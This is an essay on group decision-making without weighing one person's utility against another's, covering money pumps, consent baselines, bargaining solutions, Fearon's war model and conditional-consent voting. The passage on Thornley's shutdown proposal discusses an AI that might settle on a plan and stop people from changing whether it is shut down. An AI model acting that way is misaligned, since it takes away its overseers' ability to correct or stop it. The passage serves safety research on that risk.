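Petersen answers with the example of a mule that is both hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. If the hay and the water are each five metres away in different directions, we can predict where the mule will end up as soon as it starts walking. But with the same preferences, it could just as well have gone the other way.

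We can find a utility function to fit any single sequence of choices, but an agent with a gap in its ranking differs from one with a complete ranking in what it might do in other situations. An agent that may take either P or R could be treating them as tied. The small-improvement test can rule that out, because an agent with a gap may still take P after we improve R slightly.

An unexpected offer can make an agent act as if it preferred one of two options it hasn't ranked. If the group gives up Q for P and then discovers that it could have S, Petersen's rule requires it to refuse, even though it hasn't ranked P against S. But Petersen proved that this effect has a limit. Suppose the options can be sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but no two from different classes. The best option in each class then always remains open to the agent, whatever it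 was offered before. Here the classes are P alone, R alone, and Q, S and D together, so the group never has to treat one of P, Q and R as better than another.

This dispute started with Thornley's proposal to train AI systems to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between shorter and longer runs, so that they have no reason to resist or cause their own shutdown. Wentworth worries that such a system would settle on a plan in which somebody presses the shutdown button, or one in which nobody does, and then stop people from changing the outcome. Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans isn't enough to prevent this, and relies on the proposal's other requirements instead.

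Thornley has also admitted that agents may not protect their gaps. Someone who prefers tea to coffee has a reason not to let anyone reverse that preference, because she would then end up with coffee. But if she has a gap between tea and coffee, she loses nothing, in her own view, when it turns into a preference for either. This is less of a problem for a committee, because agent 2 would have good reason to object if somebody proposed to fill the gap between P and R in favour of P.

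### Does rationality require a complete ranking?

Gustafsson thinks it does, and describes a money pump that is supposed to force an agent with gaps to lose. It works against agents who take sensible precautions. In the original souring case, a cautious agent would keep Q, because moving to P can't lead to anything that ranks above Q but might lead to S. Gustafsson's new pump uses this caution against the agent. Translated into the five-option example, the group again starts with Q and hears up to four offers:

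| Offer | If the group accepts | If the group refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets S | It hears offer 2 |
| 2 | It gets D | It hears offer 3 |
| 3 | It gets P | It hears offer 4 |
| 4 | It gets a slightly worse version of P | It keeps Q |

The group reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 it may choose either option, because it hasn't ranked Q against the worse version of P. At offer 3 it should take P, since refusing might lead to the worse version and can't lead to anything that ranks above P. At offer 2 it is therefore choosing between D and P, which are unranked, so it might take D. At offer 1, refusing might lead to D and can't lead to anything that ranks above S, so it accepts S, although it could have kept Q by refusing all four offers.

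One objection is that the group should simply refuse all four offers, and so needs no safeguard against choosing badly. Gustafsson replies that only the options still available should matter at each step, not those the group has already turned down. On this view, a group that reaches offer 4 has no reason to stick to a plan of keeping Q. Gustafsson considers this view at least as plausible when the agent is sure what it will do later.

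Thornley's and Petersen's rules both reject this principle, because they let earlier options affect later choices. That seems reasonable for a group. If the agents have agreed not to end up with anything worse than Q, they still have a reason to refuse S after Q is no longer available. *There are no coherence theorems* also stresses that conclusions drawn from money pumps aren't theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that might be false.

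The result matters for transitivity too. Gustafsson's earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argued that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete. The 2022 book therefore has to establish completeness before it can argue for transitivity.

In 2001, the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden reached a different conclusion by looking only at what agents do. They showed that, under their definitions, an agent can be invulnerable to money pumps and take every opportunity for gain while violating all the usual consistency assumptions. To derive a complete and transitive ranking, they had to add two conditions. The two results are compatible because Gustafsson also adds conditions, including the one about sunk costs. Someone who only wants to avoid exploitation doesn't have to accept them.

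A committee with vetoes avoids Gustafsson's pump without planning. Both agents prefer Q to S and to D, so they refuse the first two offers, and agent 2 vetoes the other two, so they keep Q. But if the same committee starts with S and can reach Q only through P, agent 2's veto leaves it with S.

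## Baselines, vetoes and the set of acceptable options

When every member of a committee has a veto, the committee never moves to an option that any member likes less than the status quo. A group that can't agree on weights can use the same rule. It first needs a baseline, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. The acceptable set contains every option that all parties find at least as good as the baseline.

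In the five-option example, the baseline is the status quo, D, which is worth 2 to each agent. Agent 2 would get nothing under P, so it vetoes P, and agent 1 vetoes R for the same reason. Q, S and D are acceptable, and both agents prefer Q to the other two. They therefore agree on Q, which no weighted sum selects.

Nobody has to compare one agent's gain with the other's loss, because each agent compares an option only with her own position under D. If we doubled agent 2's numbers or added 5 to all of agent 1's, the same options would pass. Adding a sixth option also wouldn't change which of the original five pass.

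Under this rule, an option fails if anyone can't rank it against the baseline. If a resident can't rank a new dam against the river as it is, she doesn't judge the dam to be at least as good, so it is rejected. The group could instead let people veto only options they think are worse than the baseline. More options would then pass, but agreement would mean only that nobody thought the option was worse.

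### Moving the baseline

The result depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. In the table, the options stay the same and only the baseline changes.

| If there is no agreement | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Acceptable options | Pareto-efficient ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D continues | 2 | 2 | Q, S, D | Q |
| The shared system collapses | 0 | 0 | All five | P, Q, R |
| Only agent 2 suffers | 2 | 0 | P, Q, S, D | P, Q |
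| Agent 1 takes control | 10 | 0 | P | P |
| A coin flip decides between P and R | 5 | 5 | None | None |

If both agents would get nothing without an agreement, requiring both to consent rules out no options. If they would otherwise flip a coin, each expects 5, and no option on the list gives both of them that much.

When only agent 2 suffers, P becomes acceptable, although it is agent 2's worst option. Agent 1 therefore has a reason to make agent 2's fallback worse, even if doing so doesn't improve agent 1's own fallback.

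A group that can't agree on weights may also fail to agree on a baseline. Suppose an upstream town diverted most of a river last year. If the baseline is the river as it is now, the upstream town can veto giving any water back. If the baseline is the river before the diversion, the downstream town can veto the diversion. The consent rule can't settle which baseline is right, because it can't be applied without one.

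### Rules that everyone ranks above no rule

The philosopher Gerald Gaus's general answer is to measure consent against having no rule at all. His *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State* (2010) starts from the principle that coercive laws must be justified to all members of the public. People needn't share a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* compares this to a trade of apples for bananas, which makes sense to both traders even if neither understands why the other wants the fruit.

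In *Précis*, a summary of his 2011 book *The Order of Public Reason*, Gaus imagines "Members of the Public" who compare proposed rules two at a time. Each member also decides which rules are worse than having no rule on the matter. The rules that everyone ranks above having no rule form the eligible set.

Andrew Lister (2011), in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, retells Gaus's example of four people and four possible laws:

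| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Alf | A, B, C, no law, D |
| Betty | B, A, D, no law, C |
| Charlie | C, A, B, D, no law |
| Doris | D, A, B, no law, C |

Betty and Doris veto C, and Alf vetoes D, which leaves A and B. Charlie and Doris both lose their favourite law, but each still prefers A or B to nothing.

Gaus also removes any rule if everyone prefers some other rule to it. This step removes nothing here, because Betty prefers B to A and the others prefer A to B. Ganghof (2012), in *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy?*, describes the same two steps in the opposite order. The order makes no difference, because if everyone prefers a rule to an eligible one, they must also prefer that rule to having no rule. The remaining rules form the optimal eligible set, and a society needs some further way to choose from it.

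### Is the baseline biased?

Existing rules have to pass Gaus's consent test too, so the test doesn't directly protect whatever already exists, which is an obvious worry about consent rules. Gaus thinks people apply the test whenever they reject an old custom as a mere taboo or a product of oppression. Matthew Lister's (2011) review of *The Order of Public Reason* explains that the default is "blameless liberty", in which an area of life is nobody else's business. But this default favours people who do well without rules, such as a factory owner who is happy with no rule about smoke even though the neighbours need one.

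Gaus wanted to build a similar bias into legislatures. As Ganghof explains, Gaus argued in 1996 that passing an ineligible law is a worse mistake than failing to pass an eligible one, so laws should need more than a simple majority. He reaffirmed this in the 2011 book. Ganghof replies that if everyone agrees which laws are eligible, there are no tyrannical laws to guard against, and blocking an eligible law leaves everybody worse off. If people disagree about eligibility, a bias against legislation needs its own justification, since Gaus also held that lawmaking should treat all positions equally unless there is a conclusive reason not to. A supermajority requirement can also make it harder to repeal a bad law.

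A harder problem is deciding what counts as one proposal. Andrew Lister considers property rights and public support for high culture. If people judge the two separately, property rights pass and support for culture fails, because some people reasonably object to paying for opera. If they judge a package of both against having neither, the package passes, because hardly anyone would give up property rights to avoid paying for opera. Three policies can be combined into seven packages, and each only has to be better than having none of the policies, which is close to anarchy.

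Gaus argues that we should treat two issues as separate only if every reasonable person thinks they are. Some people accept property rights only if a welfare system comes with them, so they can't say whether they accept property rights until they know about welfare. Gaus would therefore judge the two together. Lister accepts that some policies can't be separated, but argues that we should otherwise separate them as far as possible, so that an unpopular policy can't pass because of the policy it is paired with.

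A related libertarian objection is that even if everyone prefers a redistributive state to no state, its extra coercion over a smaller state may also need everyone's consent. Gaus rejects this because, if Alf wants a little coercion and Betty wants more, Betty may think the benefits begin only at the higher level, so Alf can't assume that she accepts his smaller amount. Lister points out that this doesn't help when Betty does accept the smaller amount, because Alf can still ask why he should accept the rest. But if every increase needs unanimous consent, the reasonable citizen who wants the least coercion comes close to dictating the outcome. Egalitarians also deny that the smaller state is less coercive, since it uses force to keep people off others' property.

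### Empty sets and idealised people

The more varied people's values are, the more likely it is that somebody ranks each proposal below the baseline. If no proposal passes, Gaus's theory leaves people free to do as they like, which is acceptable for hairstyles but not for violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. People have a strong interest in having some shared rules, so they should accept many that they don't much like. Gaus and John Rawls also argue that people who already live together share enough ideas and practices to make it unlikely that every proposal will fail. Both replies work better for basic rules, such as a ban on assault, than for the details of tax law.

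Gaus reduces the number of vetoes further by idealising the people who hold them. Real people, he notes, can refuse "because of obstinacy, selfishness, laziness, perversity, or confusion". The Members of the Public are therefore improved versions of real people, and have reasoned roughly as well as a normal, conscientious person would. Gaus doesn't make them perfectly rational, and he argues that even perfect reasoners would disagree because they would start from different beliefs and revise them in different orders.

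Critics object that someone else then decides what a person would have agreed to. Baccarini (2013), in *Having a Reason and Distributive Justice in The Order of Public Reason*, gives the example of a religious community whose members feel insulted when outsiders tell them what follows from their own beliefs. Gaus replies that demanding that Alf live as Betty sees fit is different from asking him to act on reasons he already has. He adds that Betty can overrule Alf's account of his own reasons only if her case is beyond reasonable doubt. Baccarini thinks this brings Gaus close to requiring people's actual agreement, and doesn't regard that as a bad result.

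Actual agreement is also more useful than hypothetical agreement when parties can leave. If agent 2 refuses P, proving that it would have accepted P if it were more thoughtful won't keep it in the group.

### The price of unanimity

Even small chances of refusal add up. If 20 independent parties each accept a proposal with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them accept is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. For an even chance of unanimity, each would have to accept with a probability of about 97%. Allowing a few objectors makes a large difference:

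| Objectors allowed, out of 20 | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 4 | 96% |

The group could also consider more proposals. If it considers ten unrelated ones, the chance that at least one gets unanimous support is about 73%. Real negotiators do better because they can change a proposal to win over whoever objects, but that takes time.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made this trade-off the centre of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They considered, from one member's point of view, how many people should have to agree before a group acts. As the number rises, she runs less risk that others will impose a decision on her, and under unanimity that risk disappears. But agreement takes longer to reach, especially near unanimity, when each person who has yet to agree can hold out for a better deal. She should favour the number that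 minimises the sum of the expected harm from others' decisions and the expected burden of reaching agreement.

Someone choosing a group's voting rules would require more people to agree on some decisions than on others. She might want near-unanimity before the group can take someone's house, but let a few people choose the day for rubbish collection. Buchanan and Tullock still wanted unanimous agreement on the voting rules themselves. They thought this was easier to get than agreement on each law, because people who choose rules for the distant future don't know which side they will be on.

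Adding the two costs puts them on a single scale, but since both are one person's own costs, it doesn't require comparing costs between people. Different people may still prefer different rules.

Douglas Rae argued in 1969 that such a person should choose simple majority rule, and Michael Taylor proved it the same year. They assumed that she wants to get her way as often as possible, and that everyone is equally likely to support or oppose each proposal, independently of the others. With five voters, the average results over 32 proposals are as follows:

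| Votes needed | She gets her way | A proposal she supports fails | A proposal she opposes passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 | 17 | 15 | 0 |

With an odd number of voters, majority rule always puts more people on the winning side than on the losing side. It therefore gives someone who is equally likely to be any of the voters the best chance of winning.

The theorem assumes that, for each member, it is exactly as bad for a proposal she opposes to pass as for one she supports to fail. In this example, requiring four votes does better if the first outcome is more than one and a half times as bad as the second, and unanimity does best if it is more than four times as bad. So the case for a veto is strongest when the group could do something terrible to a member and weakest when the main danger is inaction.

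The theorem also assumes that nobody is permanently in the minority. If a large town and a small town hold joint votes about a shared river, and everyone votes with their own town, the small town always loses.

### Vetoes over one's own sphere

A group can reduce the number of people who have to consent by giving each member control over certain matters. Gaus calls these jurisdictional rights, and Matthew Lister's review lists private property, privacy and freedom of association as examples. Only Ann has to agree to what she reads at home, for instance. In the earlier calculation, this raises the chance of a yes from 12% to 90%.

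Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even very limited rights of this kind can conflict with the Pareto principle. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, thinking it might do him good, and would least like it to go unread.

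| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person's preference decides how the group ranks his reading the book against nobody reading it. The group then ranks "nobody" above "Prude", because Prude doesn't want to read it, and "Lewd" above "nobody", because Lewd wants to read it. But both would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle the group ranks "Prude" above "Lewd". The group's ranking is therefore a cycle, with each of the three options ranked below another.

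Leaving gaps in the ranking doesn't make it consistent, because all three comparisons are strict. It becomes consistent if a right only stops the group from ranking an option above the one the right's holder prefers. The group then ranks "Prude" above "Lewd" and leaves "nobody" unranked against both. But this ranking no longer protects either person's choice, because the group may still choose "Prude", where Prude reads a book he doesn't want to read, or "nobody", where Lewd can't read a book he wants to read.

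Philosophers and economists have proposed several other ways out:

- Allan Gibbard suggested that people can waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less. Prude therefore has a reason to give way and read it.
- Sen thought that some preferences shouldn't count. Lewd may want Prude to read the book but accept that it is none of his business. The Pareto principle then has no unanimous preference to work with, and Lewd reads it.
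- Robert Nozick argued that rights don't rank options at all. They let people fix certain features of the world, such as what they read, and the group ranks only what is left open.

Nozick's view fits well with consent. If each person uses his own right, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, and we can take that as the baseline. Both would accept a deal in which Prude reads it instead, but Lewd would veto a ban. The acceptable set therefore contains "Lewd reads it" and "Prude reads it", and the two can trade their rights if they want to.

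Sen was doubtful about such a contract, partly because somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading. The deal also depends on preferences about other people's reading, and a liberal may not want to encourage those.

### Consent requirements on particular pairs

Some decisions affect everybody and don't fall within one person's sphere. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *The preference lattice*, point out that Sen's kind of right makes sense for the colour of someone's wallpaper, but would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over part of the policy on state surveillance. They instead study a requirement that the group rank more surveillance above less only if everyone consents. A town could apply the same requirement to a public swimming pool.

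In their model, x may be protected against y, which means the group must rank x above y if anyone prefers x to y. This is stronger than an ordinary veto, which only prevents the group from ranking y above x.

Such protections can conflict with unanimity. Suppose x is protected against y and z, and y is protected against z. Ann ranks them z, x, y from best to worst, and Bob ranks them y, z, x. The group must rank x above y because Ann does, and y above z because Bob does. By transitivity it ranks x above z, although both Ann and Bob prefer z to x.

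Curello and Sinander therefore weaken the Pareto principle so that the group must follow a unanimous preference unless a chain of objections like this one forces the opposite ranking. Even this weaker principle can fail when there are four options. Suppose x is protected against the fourth option, w, as well, but no protection connects w with y or z. Ann ranks the options z, w, x, y, and Bob ranks them y, z, w, x.

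1. Ann prefers x to y, so the group ranks x above y.
2. Bob prefers y to z, so the group ranks y above z.
3. Both prefer w to x, and no chain of objections leads from x to w, so the group ranks w above x.
4. Both prefer z to w, and nothing protects w against z, so the group ranks z above w.

These rankings form a cycle. Curello and Sinander proved that a group can avoid such conflicts, whatever its members' preferences, only if the protections have one of two shapes. In a "fork", the options form a chain in which each is protected against all later ones, and the chain may split at one end into several options that aren't protected against each other. In a "shattered fork", one option is protected against several others, or several are protected against one, and any remaining options have no protections at all. With three or fewer options, the protections always have one of these shapes.

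These conditions are demanding, but a simple rule protecting the status quo meets them. In the five-option example, suppose the group may rank another option above D only if both agents consent. Agent 2 objects to P and agent 1 objects to R, so D ranks above both. Both agents prefer Q to S and S to D. The group must therefore rank Q first, S second and D third, with P and R at the bottom in either order.

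Under Arrow's independence condition, no transitive ranking that respects unanimity could put Q above both P and R. This ranking does because it drops that condition. Q ranks above P only because of what the agents think of D.

If objections only block a ranking and never reverse it, the shape of the protections doesn't matter. The Pareto ranking always respects such objections but gives the group less guidance.

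### Groups that people can decline to join

The methods described so far give everyone the same outcome. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) instead let people split into several groups, aiming to represent human values in AI systems without forcing a whole population into one consensus.

Each agent has a table of how well every option serves every value, and a set of weights on the values. Each also has two limits on how far a group's table and weights may be from her own. Two agents link if their tables and weights are close enough for both. Agents then move step by step towards those they are linked to, while a second force pulls them back towards their own views. If two linked agents drift too far apart, the link breaks. Each connected group ends up with one shared set of values, and an agent with no links stays alone.

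Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on data from 876 people who had judged six energy policies for a Dutch municipality. With the widest limits, everyone fell into one group. As the limits narrowed, the number of groups rose to 3, then 8, then 45, many of which had only one member. One of the eight groups ranked becoming the country's sustainable energy provider first, and another ranked it last. People's values were generally closer to their group's values than to the single consensus that earlier methods produce.

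They also applied the method to 36 countries in the European Values Study, using attitudes to religion, divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. Moderate limits produced two groups. The more religious group was mainly Eastern European, plus Italy and Portugal, and the other was mostly Western European. The narrowest limits produced 11 groups.

The limits in both studies came from the distances between participants' views, and nobody asked the participants how far they were willing to move. The method also doesn't guarantee that people stay within their limits, because it checks whether linked agents are close to each other now, but not whether each is still close to where she started. Suppose five equally stubborn agents hold positions 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6 on one question, and each has a limit of 1. Every agent is close enough to her neighbours, so all five link up and meet at 1.8. The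 two at the ends have each moved 1.8, nearly twice their limit. A final check against each agent's original views would fix this, but it might break up the group.

Weighted sums reappear within each group, because the shared values are those that maximise the members' total utility. This is easier to accept when people can leave. But the municipality can choose only one energy policy, and eight groups with different rankings would have to agree on it.

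## Bargaining, lotteries and what happens when agreement fails

A group often has several acceptable options, none better for everyone than the others. Bargaining theory studies how the group might settle on one without comparing one member's gain with another's.

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes the standard model of bargaining, which John Nash published in 1950. The model consists of the combinations of utilities the agents could reach by agreeing, and the baseline combination they get if any agent refuses a deal. We can read a rule for choosing a deal either as a prediction of what bargainers will do or as advice to an arbitrator.

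### The Nash solution

Nash's rule selects the acceptable deal with the largest product of gains. If a deal gives the agents u₁ and u₂, and the baseline gives them d₁ and d₂, the rule maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

In the five-option example, the baseline is 2 for each agent. The product is 2 × 2 = 4 for Q, 1 for S and 0 for D, so the rule selects Q.

If the agents can also agree on lotteries, they can choose an even chance of P and R. This lottery is worth 5 to each agent, so it has a product of 3 × 3 = 9 and beats Q. As before, this works only if the loser can't back out.

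Nash proved that, when lotteries are available, only this rule meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the deal is Pareto-efficient.
- **Symmetry:** if the two agents are in identical positions, they get equal utilities.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the zero point or the unit of an agent's utilities doesn't change the deal.
- **Contraction independence:** if some of the deals the agents didn't choose turn out to be impossible, they keep the deal they chose.

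The proof starts by choosing units so that the baseline is (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is (1, 1). No available deal can have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that deal and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1. If every deal adding up to 2 or less were available, the agents would be in identical positions, so efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). The deals that are actually available are among these and include (1, 1), so by contraction independence it is still the solution.

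### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Contraction independence is the most disputed condition. Suppose two agents get nothing without a deal and can agree on any lottery over three deals worth (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75). Nash's rule selects (75, 75). If a fourth deal worth (100, 70) becomes available, the rule selects that instead, because the product of the two agents' payoffs is 7,000 rather than 5,625. Agent 2 loses five units, even though the agents have more deals to choose from and agent 1's best possible result is still 100.

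Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of conditions. They kept the first three and replaced the fourth with individual monotonicity, which means that new deals can't hurt an agent unless they change the best result that somebody else could hope for. Only one rule for two agents meets these conditions. Let a₁ and a₂ be the most each agent could get from any acceptable deal. The rule selects the efficient deal at which

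(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂).

Each agent therefore gets the same fraction of her largest possible gain. When the fourth deal is added, both agents get about 77, so agent 2 benefits from it. In the five-option example with lotteries, neither agent can get more than 8, because the other would refuse anything below 2. The rule gives each agent half of her largest possible gain, which again means an even chance of P and R.

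### Is the Nash product a single scale after all?

The Nash product is a form of scalarisation that doesn't require choosing weights first. Doubling agent 2's utilities doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged.

When lotteries are available, the Nash deal also has the highest weighted sum of gains if each agent's weight is 1 divided by her gain from that deal. But we can calculate these weights only once we know the deal, so they can't justify it.

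Nash's rule relies on attitudes to risk instead of interpersonal comparisons. In Kıbrıs's main example, the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate over a tariff between 0 and 1. The EU wants a low tariff and the country wants a high one. If each side's utility changes at a constant rate with the tariff, they settle on 1/2. If the country is more cautious, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, Nash's rule lowers the tariff to 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lowers it to 0.38. Bargainers therefore have an incentive to seem less cautious than they are. Real negotiations may work this way, but it isn't obvious why an arbitrator should make cautious people accept worse deals.

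de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, asked whether Nash's argument requires us to measure how strongly people prefer things. He restated the conditions in terms of goods and people's rankings of lotteries, without assuming any utility numbers. Nash's solution was again the only one left after he added the condition that preferences about unattainable outcomes don't matter. So the argument doesn't need a measure of intensity, but it does need each bargainer to have a complete ranking of lotteries.

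If we know only how each agent orders the outcomes themselves, we have far fewer rules to choose from. Kıbrıs reports a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley that, for two agents with infinitely many possible outcomes, the only rules that depend solely on the agents' orderings either make one agent a dictator or always select disagreement.

### Rewarding threats

Critics also charge that Nash's rule favours whoever can make the more damaging threat. In the five-option example with lotteries, the efficient acceptable deals all have utilities that add up to 10. Nash's rule then gives agent 1

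(10 + d₁ − d₂) / 2,

so agent 1 benefits from anything that lowers agent 2's baseline by more than its own.

| What agent 1 threatens | Baseline | Nash deal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 2) | (5, 5) |
| To harm agent 2 at no cost to itself | (2, 0) | (6, 4) |
| To harm agent 2 at a cost of one unit to itself | (1, 0) | (5.5, 4.5) |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same results here. Agent 1 gains from the last threat even though carrying it out would leave both agents worse off.

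This may be a strength for someone predicting what bargainers will do. Kıbrıs describes a model in which two people take turns making offers until one accepts. As they become more patient, the result approaches the Nash solution. An arbitrator, however, shouldn't want to reward threats. She could use a baseline that ignores them, but the parties may not agree on one.

### Why agents fight when a deal would suit both

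Threats would matter less if nobody ever had to carry them out. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when fighting uses up resources they could have shared.

Suppose two states can divide $100, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. If they care only about the average amount they get, any division that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

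Suppose the whole prize is worth 1 to each side, A wins a war with probability p, and the costs of war are c₁ for A and c₂ for B. Both then prefer peace if A's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Fearon measures these costs relative to what is at stake, so the range shrinks as the two sides care more about winning. The range doesn't disappear as long as fighting costs something, the prize can be divided, and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

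States might still fight for three reasons:

- **Private information.** If both states are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 satisfies both. They could compare what they know about their armies, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.
- **Commitment problems.** One side may have an incentive to break the agreement later, and nobody can force it to comply.
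- **Indivisible stakes.** Some disputes seem to have only two possible results, such as which of two princes becomes king.

Fearon found the third reason the least convincing. States can often compensate the loser with money or concessions on other issues, and they could in principle take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But domestic politics may rule out such solutions, and the experiments on sacred values suggest that offering money can make some people angrier.

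Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the problem with indivisible stakes is one of commitment. If a state has a 70% chance of winning a war, both sides would do better to hold a lottery that gives that state a 70% chance of the prize than to fight. But the loser of the lottery might fight anyway.

Commitment problems can also arise when power shifts quickly. Suppose two states share $100 this year and $100 next year. The winner of a war takes everything that remains, but war destroys 10% of it. State 1 has a 20% chance of winning this year and an 80% chance next year.

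If they fight now, state 2 expects 0.8 × $180 = $144 and state 1 expects $36. Both would prefer a peaceful split of $150 and $50. But state 2 can get at most $100 of its share this year. Next year, state 1 could expect $72 from a war, so it won't accept less, which leaves at most $28 for state 2. State 2 can count on at most $128 from peace, which is less than the $144 it expects from war, so it attacks now. Neither state is mistaken about anything, and state 1 would promise more if state 2 could hold it to the promise.

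Powell thinks private information explains long wars poorly, because the two sides learn about each other by fighting. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

### Making disagreement less costly

Agents who can't agree on a deal may still be able to agree on ways to make their disagreement less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, has since published a research agenda on it. AI systems are a natural application because they may be able to make commitments that others can check.

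Suppose the two agents in the five-option example each demand their favourite option, and clashing demands would wreck the shared system, leaving each with −10. They could agree in advance to keep the status quo, D, if their demands clash. Each would then get 2 instead of −10, and they wouldn't have to agree on what deal is fair. Similarly, two armies could simulate a war and honour the result.

A surrogate goal instead protects against threats by diverting them to something worthless. For example, a blackmailer might threaten to destroy the records of a company that uses an AI agent to negotiate. The company could design the agent to give slightly higher priority to protecting a worthless file than to protecting the records. The blackmailer would then do at least as well by threatening the file, and the company would lose nothing it valued if the blackmailer carried out that threat.

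*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that others have to believe the agent has the new goal. If the blackmailer ignores that goal and threatens the records anyway, the company may have made its agent behave worse.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes several further limits:

- Making conflict cheaper can encourage higher demands. An agent who would have settled for Q to avoid −10 may insist on P if the worst result is 2. Each side therefore has reason to take part only if the other's demands stay the same as they would have been otherwise.
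- To check this, each agent may need to know what the other would have done in a situation that never arose.
- The agents may insist on different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem.
- An improvement on the agents' usual strategies may still be worse than some third strategy that they haven't considered.
- Agents may rule out a safe Pareto improvement by making other commitments too early.

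*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses some of these problems by having each agent submit a program that can read the other's program and renegotiate if their demands clash. Each agent prefers to use such a program, and neither ends up worse off than if it had given in completely, assuming, among other things, that the agents choose their programs independently and don't expect anyone who refuses to renegotiate to punish those who are willing.

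### Voting by conditional consent

When more than two people have to agree, whoever likes the fallback has a reason to block a compromise. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, give an example with ten voters. Six favour A, which is the status quo, and four favour B, but all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. If the group keeps the status quo or takes a majority vote whenever it fails to agree, the six can block C and get A.

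Heitzig and Simmons suggest using a random ballot instead, which means drawing one voter's ballot at random and choosing that voter's favourite. The alternative to C is then a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. Everyone prefers C to that lottery, so they all have a reason to support it. Voters don't need complete rankings, as long as each has a clear favourite and can make a few comparisons with the lottery.

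But a single voter can still block the compromise. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, therefore developed maximal partial consensus, or MaxParC, which lets people make their approval conditional on other people's. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means the voter approves the option if fewer than 30% of voters don't approve it. A rating of 0 means the voter never approves it, and 100 means the voter always does.

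Suppose five voters rate a compromise at 100, 70, 50, 30 and 0. To find who approves it, we sort the ratings from lowest to highest and look for the first one greater than the percentage of ballots before it. The voter who gave that rating and everyone after them approve.

| Rating | Ballots before it | Approves? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No |
| 30 | 20% | Yes |
| 50 | 40% | Yes |
| 70 | 60% | Yes |
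| 100 | 80% | Yes |

Four voters approve and 20% don't, so all four conditions hold. Small differences in the ratings can matter a lot. If the ratings were 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0, nobody would approve, because each voter would need one more person to approve.

The group draws one ballot at random from those that approve at least one option. Of the options the drawn voter approves, the one with the most approvals from the whole group wins. The average rating breaks ties, and a random draw settles any that remain. If nobody approves anything, the option with the highest average rating wins.

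In the example, if every other option has fewer than four approvals and the fifth voter approves only her favourite, the compromise has an 80% chance of winning and her favourite has a 20% chance.

The conditions also discourage free riding. With ordinary approvals, a few voters could stop approving a popular compromise and give their share of the winning probability to their own favourite, while everyone else kept approving the compromise. Under MaxParC, the others can set their ratings so that they stop approving it too if those few voters do.

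Heitzig and colleagues proved that any group of voters can guarantee an option a chance of winning at least equal to the group's share of the electorate. Under majority rule, a 49% minority cannot guarantee any option a chance of winning. The table applies their results to three factions with 55%, 25% and 20% of the voters, each with a favourite that the others dislike. It shows outcomes that no faction or coalition can improve for itself by voting differently.

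| Available compromise | Majority voting | MaxParC |
|---|---|---|
| None | Largest faction's favourite | Each faction's favourite, with chances of 55%, 25% and 20% |
| One that the two larger factions like | Largest faction's favourite | The compromise 80%, smallest faction's favourite 20% |
| One that all three factions like | Largest faction's favourite | The compromise for certain |

In the five-option example, the two agents wouldn't agree on Q, because both would prefer the draw between P and R. If Q were worth 6 to each, both would give it a positive rating and it would win for certain. But MaxParC doesn't guarantee either agent the baseline. To guarantee it, the group would first have to remove P and R from the ballot, which would make Q both agents' favourite.

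### How well does it work?

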